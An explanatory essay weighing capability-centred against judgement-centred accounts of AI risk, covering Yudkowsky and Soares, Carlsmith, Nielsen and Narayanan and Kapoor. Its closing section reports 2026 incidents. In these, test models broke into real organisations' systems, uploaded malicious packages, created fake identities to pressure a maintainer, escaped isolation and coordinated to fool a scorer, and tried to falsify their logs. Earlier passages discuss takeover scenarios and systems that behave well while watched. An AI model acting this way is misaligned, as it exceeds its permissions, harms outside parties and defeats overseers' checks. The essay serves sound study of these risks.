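# Whether AI risks stem mainly from capability or from effects on human judgement and values

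## The two accounts and how to tell them apart

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where the main danger lies. On the *capability account*, it lies in what AI systems can do, above all if they act against human interests and nobody can stop them. The typical disaster is a machine that escapes human control. On the *judgement account*, the main danger is that people who take advice and information from AI every day, most of it plausible and much of it good, will over the years see their own judgement weaken or their values drift. An obedient assistant could have this effect, so the judgement account doesn't depend on AI escaping human control.

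People can agree that both dangers are real and still disagree about which is greater, and their answer affects policy. A government that mainly fears AI escaping human control will test models and limit what they can access, while one that mainly fears people becoming dependent on AI will look at schools, ministries and the design of chatbots.

### The terms

*Capability* means what a system can achieve across tasks, whatever its aims. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims that its developers, users or society did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes two routes to misalignment. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making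 the answers more accurate. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. When researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place and then moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

*Loss of control* is a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or very costly. Bengio and colleagues say it would require three things: the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The capability account therefore depends on more than capability. A highly capable system with no tendency to resist people would not meet all three conditions, and neither would a badly misaligned system that can only answer simple questions. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities,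 which include hiding behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and defeating countermeasures. Their evidence stops at December 2025, and models have become considerably stronger since. Experts disagree about the worst outcomes. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch them.

*Judgement* is the ability of a person or an institution to form accurate beliefs, weigh what matters and decide accordingly. *Values* are the lasting principles by which a person evaluates actions and outcomes, such as a conviction that animals should not suffer, as distinct from passing preferences, such as a wish for fish tonight. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) builds on that distinction and calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that, in a given situation, they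 hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might leave her with accurate facts but press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic need above the forest. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but run short of time and submit an AI-drafted public comment that does not express her position. More accurate information would help only in the first case.

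Reliance on AI could weaken judgement through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and *deskilling*, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Bengio and colleagues report two relevant studies. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a machine's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In the other study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Each study covered one narrow task over a short period, and neither provides evidence about values.

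### One adviser for a billion people

A developer builds an AI assistant by training a large neural network on a vast amount of text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the enormous set of numbers on which its behaviour depends. The developer then adjusts the weights further to make the model useful in conversation, partly using people's ratings of its answers. This later stage shapes much of the assistant's manner, such as how readily it agrees and how firmly it makes recommendations. The developer then runs many identical copies of the model at once, and each user talks to one of them. CTV News reported in 2026 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced more than one billion active users.

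People have always taken bad advice, but the errors add up differently when one model advises everyone. Suppose each of N human advisers leans a little one way or the other on some question, independently of the rest, with a typical lean of size s. Averaged over everyone they advise, the leans mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of s/√N. For a million advisers, that is a thousandth of s. If one model advises all the same people, the whole of s remains. Human advisers are not really independent, because they read the same textbooks and newspapers, so their leans never cancel this well.

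A company that finds a bad habit in its model can also correct it for all its users in one update, which nobody can do for a million doctors. A shared habit also doesn't have to produce a shared opinion. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, would push a socialist and a libertarian in opposite directions.

### Both worries are old

Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener was a mathematician and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His most everyday example is a bottle factory set to maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before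 he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway growth. He reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

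The judgement account goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was startled by how quickly people confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he concluded that people "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Angus, 1979, *Wisdom and Machines*). He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the "correct" decision in a courtroom or a clinic. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he still objected, because the computer would decide on grounds that no human being should be willing to accept.

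The early sources of the two accounts overlap somewhat. In 1960 Wiener also raised a worry about human judgement, writing that automation takes away the designer's and operator's effective understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions.

### What "mainly" could mean

The claim that AI is dangerous *mainly* for one reason can mean at least three things. If the two sides mean different things by it, they can't settle which reason is the main one.

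It can be a statement about expected harm. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that people use "risk" to mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity, which is expected harm. On this reading, a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction could easily outweigh a near-certain but modest decline in people's ability to think, though the harm from that decline would first have to be quantified.

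The dangers also overlap, which is a worse difficulty than the missing figure. Suppose that a catastrophe of size H requires both a capable, misaligned system (probability a) and a failure of human judgement to catch it in time (probability b, given the system). The expected harm is a × b × H, or 0.1H if a = 0.2 and b = 0.5. Removing either the dangerous system or the human failure would prevent all of that harm, so crediting each account with what its own remedy would prevent counts the same harm twice. A ranking by expected harm is therefore clear only for harms that one danger can produce without the other.

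"Mainly" can also refer to the deeper cause. A defender of the capability account may say that people lean on AI because it is good, so capability comes first and dependence follows. A defender of the judgement account may answer that people chose to build and deploy these systems, and that poor choices came before any dangerous machine. ELIZA counts against the first argument, at least in its simple form, since a program with almost no capability drew people into confiding in it. But the second argument has no natural stopping point. Every bad choice has causes of its own, and somebody has to say where the explanation should end. (The depth of a cause is also a different matter from the speed of the catastrophe, which is what Kasirzadeh has in view in contrasting decisive risk, through one abrupt event, with accumulative risk, through many smaller harms that build up.)

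Finally, the word can refer to where it is best to intervene. In the example above, halving a does as much good as halving b, so the money should go wherever halving is cheaper. Which is cheaper depends on who is spending. A ministry cannot do much about how an AI company trains its models, but it can make sure that its own staff still check what the models produce. The company can change how it trains its models, but it cannot do much about whether the ministry's staff check them. The two could therefore agree on all the facts and still be right to spend their money differently.

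### Weaker judgement as a cause of harm and as a harm

The judgement account contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that weaker judgement leads to disasters, because people who can no longer check a machine's advice will miss a critical error. An essay in Social Europe applies this claim to institutions. A UK government trial found that an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day. The essay argues that such savings tempt institutions to cut the junior posts where officials learn judgement, so that years later too few people can tell when a confident, well-formatted output is wrong.

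The trial supports only the claim about saved minutes. The rest of the chain is a plausible argument, but nobody has yet observed the whole sequence. Bengio and colleagues discuss the further step, in which degraded decision-making leaves people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and call such possibilities highly speculative. If that step did happen, effects on judgement would lead to the catastrophe described in the capability account. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by separating *active* loss of control, in which systems undermine human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses.

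The other claim is that the loss of judgement is itself the harm, even if nothing goes wrong afterwards. This was Weizenbaum's point about the "correct" decision. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, even with good intentions. They suggest that, at the extreme, people would become substrates through which AI lives. Accident counts could not refute this claim, because it does not predict accidents. It rests on a view of what makes a human life go well, and readers who do not share that view will find little to fear as long as the AI's advice is good.

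An obvious objection to this claim is that it proves too much, since people have always handed skills over to tools. Sharma and colleagues accept the point, but say a lost skill matters only if it was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters, or acting on it. On their view, someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost no power that matters. Deference is not bad in itself either, as when children defer to their parents. This reply meets the objection by making the claim much narrower, and some cases remain hard to classify. It is not obvious, for example, whether people who can no longer write their own letters of condolence have lost only a skill or also some of their ability to sense what matters and act on it.

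### Four questions to put to a case

Whether a particular incident, experiment or argument supports one account over the other depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What did the system's capability contribute?
2. Which human judgement failed or changed?
3. Would fixing either one alone have prevented the harm?
4. Could people have noticed what was happening and reversed it?

A good test of how much capability contributed to a harm is whether a weaker system would have done the same damage. Given the same access, it often could have. A mediocre program with permission to move money can do more harm than a brilliant one that can only talk, so the test has to separate the system's abilities from the permissions people granted it.

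When human judgement contributes to harm, it matters whose judgement it was (a user's, a developer's, an official's) and whether it failed or changed. Judgement has failed if a tired official skips a check, but it has changed if the official no longer knows how to make the check after two years of using an assistant. Almost every accident involves some human failure, so the judgement account should be tested by its distinctive prediction, which is that people's judgement will change lastingly.

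There are four possible answers to whether fixing the system or human judgement alone would have prevented the harm. If only a different system would have prevented it, the case supports the capability account. If only better judgement would have, it supports the judgement account. If either would have been enough, the harm needed both, as in the a × b × H example, and the case doesn't show which matters more. If neither would have been enough, the cause is something else, perhaps commercial competition or bad law.

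Noticing a harm and reversing it are separate problems. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his body gives him no information about his position. People may likewise have an off switch and not know until too late when to use it. The Social Europe essay describes a slower version of this problem. Institutions measure their output, the one thing AI reliably keeps up, so their figures don't reveal the loss of judgement. The essay proposes a "dependency index" to track the gap between what staff can do with the system and without it, which would help institutions notice the loss. It is less certain that they could reverse it. A clinician can presumably retrain, but if the essay is right that an institution's judgement survives in people and not in documents, that judgement takes decades to build and may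 leave with them.

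## The argument of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case for the capability account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. By superintelligence they mean an AI that far surpasses people at practically every mental task. Yudkowsky has written about the danger of smarter-than-human machines since the early 2000s, and Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded to study that danger. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Soares called for an international ban on research toward superintelligence.

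*More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, traces the book's basic argument to blog posts and papers written mostly between 2005 and 2008, when nobody knew what kind of AI would succeed.

### The steps of the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted. Developers choose a scoring rule, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its score. In ordinary software, by contrast, a programmer writes each instruction, and somebody can usually find the line responsible when the program misbehaves. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they add that AI therefore violates many assumptions people usually make about inventions, such as the assumption that the makers decide what their product is for. A developer who wants a model to value honesty can't write that value in directly, only reward answers that look honest.

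Rewarding a system's behaviour doesn't determine what it aims at, because many different aims can produce the same behaviour. The agent in the coin experiment collected the coin every time in training, but it had learned to go to a particular place rather than to seek the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and produced people who like sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories.

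The comparison with evolution is imperfect because nobody supervised human evolution, while developers can test a model and retrain it if they dislike what they find. The usual reply is that a test shows only behaviour, and a system that can recognise a test has a reason to behave well in it whatever its aims are. This reply gets stronger as systems become more capable, but it doesn't apply to a system too simple to know it is being tested.

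The next step rests on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. A superintelligence could in principle care only about making paperclips. Some philosophers object that a superintelligence would by definition surpass people in every domain, including ethics, and so would see that turning the world into paperclips is wrong. But an AI might work out what is right and still have no wish to do it, much as an atheist can be an expert on what a religion forbids without feeling bound by it.

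According to the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent system can have bad aims, but this leaves open how often developers will produce one that does. MIRI's essay *The problem* (2025) claims that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that a bad goal is likely. Most possible arrangements of steel and glass are not bridges, but engineers don't pick an arrangement at random. Whether training is more like engineering or a random draw is one of the main points in dispute, and counting possible goals can't settle it.

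Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom need to stop for fuel sometimes. An AI would have similar reasons to acquire money and computing power, and to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much once it is off. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) points out that there is no reason to expect machines that don't share our evolutionary history to lust for power, but that nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources. It credits the point to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

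A small calculation shows where capability comes in. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of achieving its aim if it does as people ask, and a 95% chance if it first secretly takes over some extra computers. If people catch it, they shut it down and its chance falls to zero. Let c be the chance of getting caught. Taking the computers pays only if 0.95 × (1 − c) is more than 0.90, so c has to be below about 5%. A clumsy system does better by behaving itself, and a system that is very good at hiding does better by stealing, though both have the same aim. A long record of good behaviour from weaker systems would then be poor evidence about stronger ones. (The calculation assumes that the system cares only about the end result. If training had made it care about having permission, stealing the computers would itself count as a failure.)

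Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. MIRI argues that AI won't stop at the human level, since programs for board games and for predicting protein structures spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before passing them. Superhuman ability may not be necessary, however. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, describes how AI systems no cleverer than skilled people could win through numbers, by quickly coming to rival humanity in population and resources. The AI would not have to hate anyone, either. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a long list of hopes that a superintelligence would find people worth keeping. They contend that people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

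Finally, developers can't learn from the failure that matters, as engineers normally would, because it would kill them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, compares the problem in his review of the book with landing on Mars. Builders can only approximate the conditions before a craft enters the Martian atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its builders failed to anticipate something. In the calculation above, c falling below 5% corresponds to entering the atmosphere. Developers can run thousands of tests before then, but only on systems that have a reason to behave.

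How much this matters depends on how suddenly AI systems become good at hiding. If they improve gradually, some will misjudge their chances and get caught, and people will learn something from each one. People will get no such warning if one generation is hopeless at hiding and the next is excellent.

### The argument as a chain of probabilities

The book's title presents its conclusion as certain, but each step of the argument can be more or less likely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) split a similar argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had come true. He used these to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies.

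| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their own situation becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
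| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, of the order of a trillion dollars | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith first circulated the report in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five factors by about a seventh, for example from 0.40 to 0.46, would double the total, and few people could say which of those two figures they believe.

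The first two factors are also out of date. Someone impressed by the progress since 2022 might set both to 1, which brings the total to about 10%. Getting close to the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares requires setting all six factors to about 0.99, which gives 94%. They therefore disagree with Carlsmith mostly about the two factors of 0.40, which concern how hard it is to build a system that doesn't seek power and whether people could stop one that did. Carlsmith has since written a critique of the book, which 80,000 Hours lists alongside others in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

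Multiplying the factors is correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps as given, but people find it hard to estimate them that way. Suppose the third, fourth and fifth steps all depend on whether an AI's aims are hard to control, and the odds of that are even. If control is hard, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers the steps separately will give each one 50% and arrive at 12.5%. The right answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. The lower figure ignores the fact that if the third step has happened, control is probably hard, so the fourth step should get 82%.

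The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. A cautious person who won't give any step more than 90% will get 53% from six steps and 28% from twelve, even if both versions describe the same events. Yudkowsky has complained for years about people splitting up arguments this way. The opposite error is also easy to make, since a vivid story with many steps can seem more likely than it is, and writing the steps down is a good way to correct this.

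The product is also the probability of only one route to disaster. It leaves out an attack by a terrorist using an obedient AI, and it fits poorly with Paul Christiano's scenario in which people lose influence gradually without any system staging a coup. So 5% was not an estimate of the total risk from AI, although people often quote it as one.

### What part human judgement plays

In the scenario in the book's middle chapters, a company trains a model called Sable, which copies itself out of the company's control. It gets people to work for it by paying some and deceiving or blackmailing others. Later it spreads an engineered disease, and the desperate survivors give it more computing power so that it can look for treatments. Human judgement fails throughout the story because something much cleverer is manipulating people, so the damage to judgement results from capability.

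Carlsmith's argument also treats the ability to manipulate people's judgement as one source of power among several. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his premises, lists persuasion and manipulation among the abilities that bring significant power, alongside scientific research, engineering and military strategy. If people became impossible to fool, a superintelligence could still hire them honestly or build robots.

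Yet several of Carlsmith's steps depend on ordinary human decisions that no AI needs to have influenced. Somebody has to deploy a system that is only superficially attractive, and somebody has to fail to stop it after the first trillion dollars of damage. Suppose that years of reliance on AI advice had left officials worse at noticing such things, and that this raised the fifth factor from 0.40 to 0.60. The total would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. (The 0.60 is invented.)

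The book doesn't include the judgement account's distinctive claim, that honest and mostly good advice can weaken people's judgement. Sable lies to people because it wants something from them. The argument from orthogonality to defeat doesn't make it any more or less likely that a user will slowly stop checking the answers of an assistant that wants nothing. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want does depend on human judgement, because governments would have to adopt it in time, on evidence that many well-informed people find unconvincing.

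### Dangerous knowledge from an obedient AI

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and quantum computing pioneer, accepts that superintelligence threatens human survival but thinks the debate about rogue AI misses the main reason. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power such systems would confer, whether people or machines wield it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill more than 90% of humanity. Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of a recipe yet. Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Several scientists who had been working toward mirror life publicly gave it up after considering the danger.

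He begins by observing that deep understanding can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that is very good at discovering how the world works will therefore find dangerous truths, including some nobody was looking for. In the 2000s, for example, researchers accidentally engineered a form of mousepox that killed every vaccinated mouse.

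Nielsen thinks that training AI to refuse dangerous requests will not be a lasting safeguard, because a system that simply seeks the truth is easier to build than one with guardrails, which people disagree about and have to keep revising. Armed forces and some open-source developers won't want guardrails, and other people can remove them. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an existing open model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

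Somebody must also want to use the recipe. Nielsen's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed dozens of people with chemical and biological weapons. A historian he quotes says police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. It had money and trained scientists, but not enough competence. Suppose one person in ten million would use a recipe for ruin in a given year if they could. The chance that someone does is about 0.01% a year if a thousand people are able to, and 63% if AI raises that number to ten million. The risk rises even though the number of people who want to destroy the world and the AI's obedience stay the same.

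Alignment research is the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. Nielsen believes that many people doing this work at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. Learning from human ratings, one of the field's successes, made ChatGPT polite enough for hundreds of millions of people to want it, and the money that followed sped up the race to build stronger systems.

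The best reply is that aligned superintelligence would also help the defenders, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA or designing vaccines quickly. Nielsen takes this seriously. Societies have usually let inventions spread and dealt with the problems afterwards, and he expects this to keep working for a while. But he doubts whether institutions can keep up when discoveries come much faster, especially since a cheap weapon may not have a cheap defence. The answer depends on facts about biology and physics that nobody knows yet, so his argument supports concern better than it supports any particular probability. His follow-up, *Which Future?* (2026), opens with an example of how such facts can surprise experts. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

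Nielsen attributes the risk to capability, but his argument does not depend on AI being misaligned. It also does not depend on AI weakening anyone's judgement or changing anyone's values, because the cultist's values were already bad. In his view, governance and defence outside the AI companies have to improve.

### The objection that capability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the view that all these arguments share. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish the risk that rising capability may give AI systems more power (the ability to change their surroundings) from the risk that more power may lead to loss of control. They accept that capability is likely to keep rising indefinitely. Believers in superintelligence, they say, give up on preventing the first risk and try to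 make all-powerful systems benevolent. Narayanan and Kapoor want to focus on preventing the first, because a system's power depends on what people let it do.

Much of their evidence concerns how slowly people adopt technology when mistakes could do serious harm. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. When hospitals did use a more complex tool, to predict sepsis, it missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to rearrange their factories around it.

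They expect the same caution to stop a paperclip maximiser. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners will switch it off and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. Organisations also have many ways to limit a system without understanding its internal workings. They can give it only the access it needs for its task, install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong, and audit what it does.

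This is a strong reply to the simplest version of the book's argument, in which a literal-minded machine gains control of the world as soon as it is deployed. It is weaker against a system that behaves well until misbehaving benefits it, as in the calculation with c. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and argue that defenders can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, but would add that engineers have to solve the problem on the first attempt.

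The objection also assumes that dangerous systems can't act until people allow them to. Narayanan and Kapoor see the risks as arising mainly from deployment, but the AI models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it needs a separate one. This is a large omission, because armed forces have a history of letting machines make decisions on which many lives depend. Nielsen's example is Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles automatically if the leadership had been killed.

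Both sides cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading helped to wipe more than a trillion dollars off share prices in 36 minutes. Nielsen uses it to show that people hand important decisions to machines, while Narayanan and Kapoor use it to show that regulators respond, since new circuit breakers followed. Both points are right, but regulators could respond because the crash was survivable, and the two sides disagree about whether the worst AI failure will be.

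Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, replied at length in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes, among other claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. He also objects to the category of "speculative risk", in which Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment. They mean a risk that further research might show to be zero, and their example is an asteroid that in early 2025 had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled it out. But astronomers did not ignore the asteroid while the figure stood at 2%. A risk that is speculative in this sense deserves more research, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but should not be treated as small just because it is speculative.

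Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. That is a fair objection to the title "AI as Normal Technology". In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant "normal" to mean mundane, and that their claim is about the long causal chain between what AI can do and what it does to society. The guide also adds evidence of slow adoption: almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even ChatGPT's billion users are little evidence of rapid adoption until someone finds out how many hours they use it and for what.

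Narayanan and Kapoor say they would be more likely to be wrong if AI became able to improve itself, as Good imagined. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this, and that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the machine, such as laws and the pace of experiments on people. Derek Thompson, a journalist who calls their essay one of the wisest he has read on AI, asks what happens if it is wrong, and gives self-improving AI as the other side's main reason for thinking it is. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that if they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong.

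They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their self-interest. They point out that tests that seem to show otherwise often measure only whether someone believes a claim at the end of a conversation, or at most whether they will give up a £20 bonus to charity. If the prediction holds, an escaped AI like Sable will have trouble recruiting helpers by persuasion alone, though it could still pay them.

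The prediction is much less reassuring about the danger in the judgement account, because changing one's mind in a conversation usually has no immediate drawback. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that the harmful effects of sycophantic chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely expected manipulation of elections had not happened.

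## AI models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their AI models had broken into the computers of real organisations during security tests. Nobody had asked the models to attack these organisations. These incidents are evidence about existing systems, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue from what future systems would have reason to do.

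Testers have a model attack computers to find out how dangerous it could be. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. To see the most the model can do, testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop the public version from helping with cyberattacks. Safety then depends largely on keeping the model away from real networks.

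### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. In all four cases it covers, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration in the exercises, which an outside partner had built. The instructions also didn't identify the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

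| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it took its target to be | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Part of the exercise | Its computing budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Couldn't find the flag and looked elsewhere | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
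| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Found login details that gave it access to the internet | Part of a simulation | The session timed out |

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. The model spent most of its session trying to upload a malicious software package to a public repository that programmers install code from. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed in order to register. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages, but one leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

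Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise signs of a real system, but explained them away after settling on a plan.

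Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had only been mistaken, its behaviour should have changed along with its stated belief. Stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless as well as biased in its reasoning.

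Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, but assumed the company had agreed to take part. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When Anthropic replayed the attack with a notice that access was not permitted, the model acted against the company in about 23% of replays, compared with 69% without the notice, and mostly just read pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely.

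In the four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to conceal anything, had goals beyond the exercises, or worked with other copies of themselves. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5, which admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told they would stay private and in 13% otherwise.

Mythos 5 behaved worse in another test, which Anthropic's assessment doesn't cover. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents created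 fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them what they were forbidden to do with it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

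OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They exploited previously unknown flaws in a service inside the test environment to reach the internet, and turned the service into a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

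The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. They soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they had read that the automatic scorer might reject flags obtained by cheating. Greenblatt reports that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

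Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected login details and access for the group, much as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. Others refused to take part. One agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. Greenblatt says they were mostly trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even so, Anthropic's finding of no concealment can't be extended to OpenAI's models.

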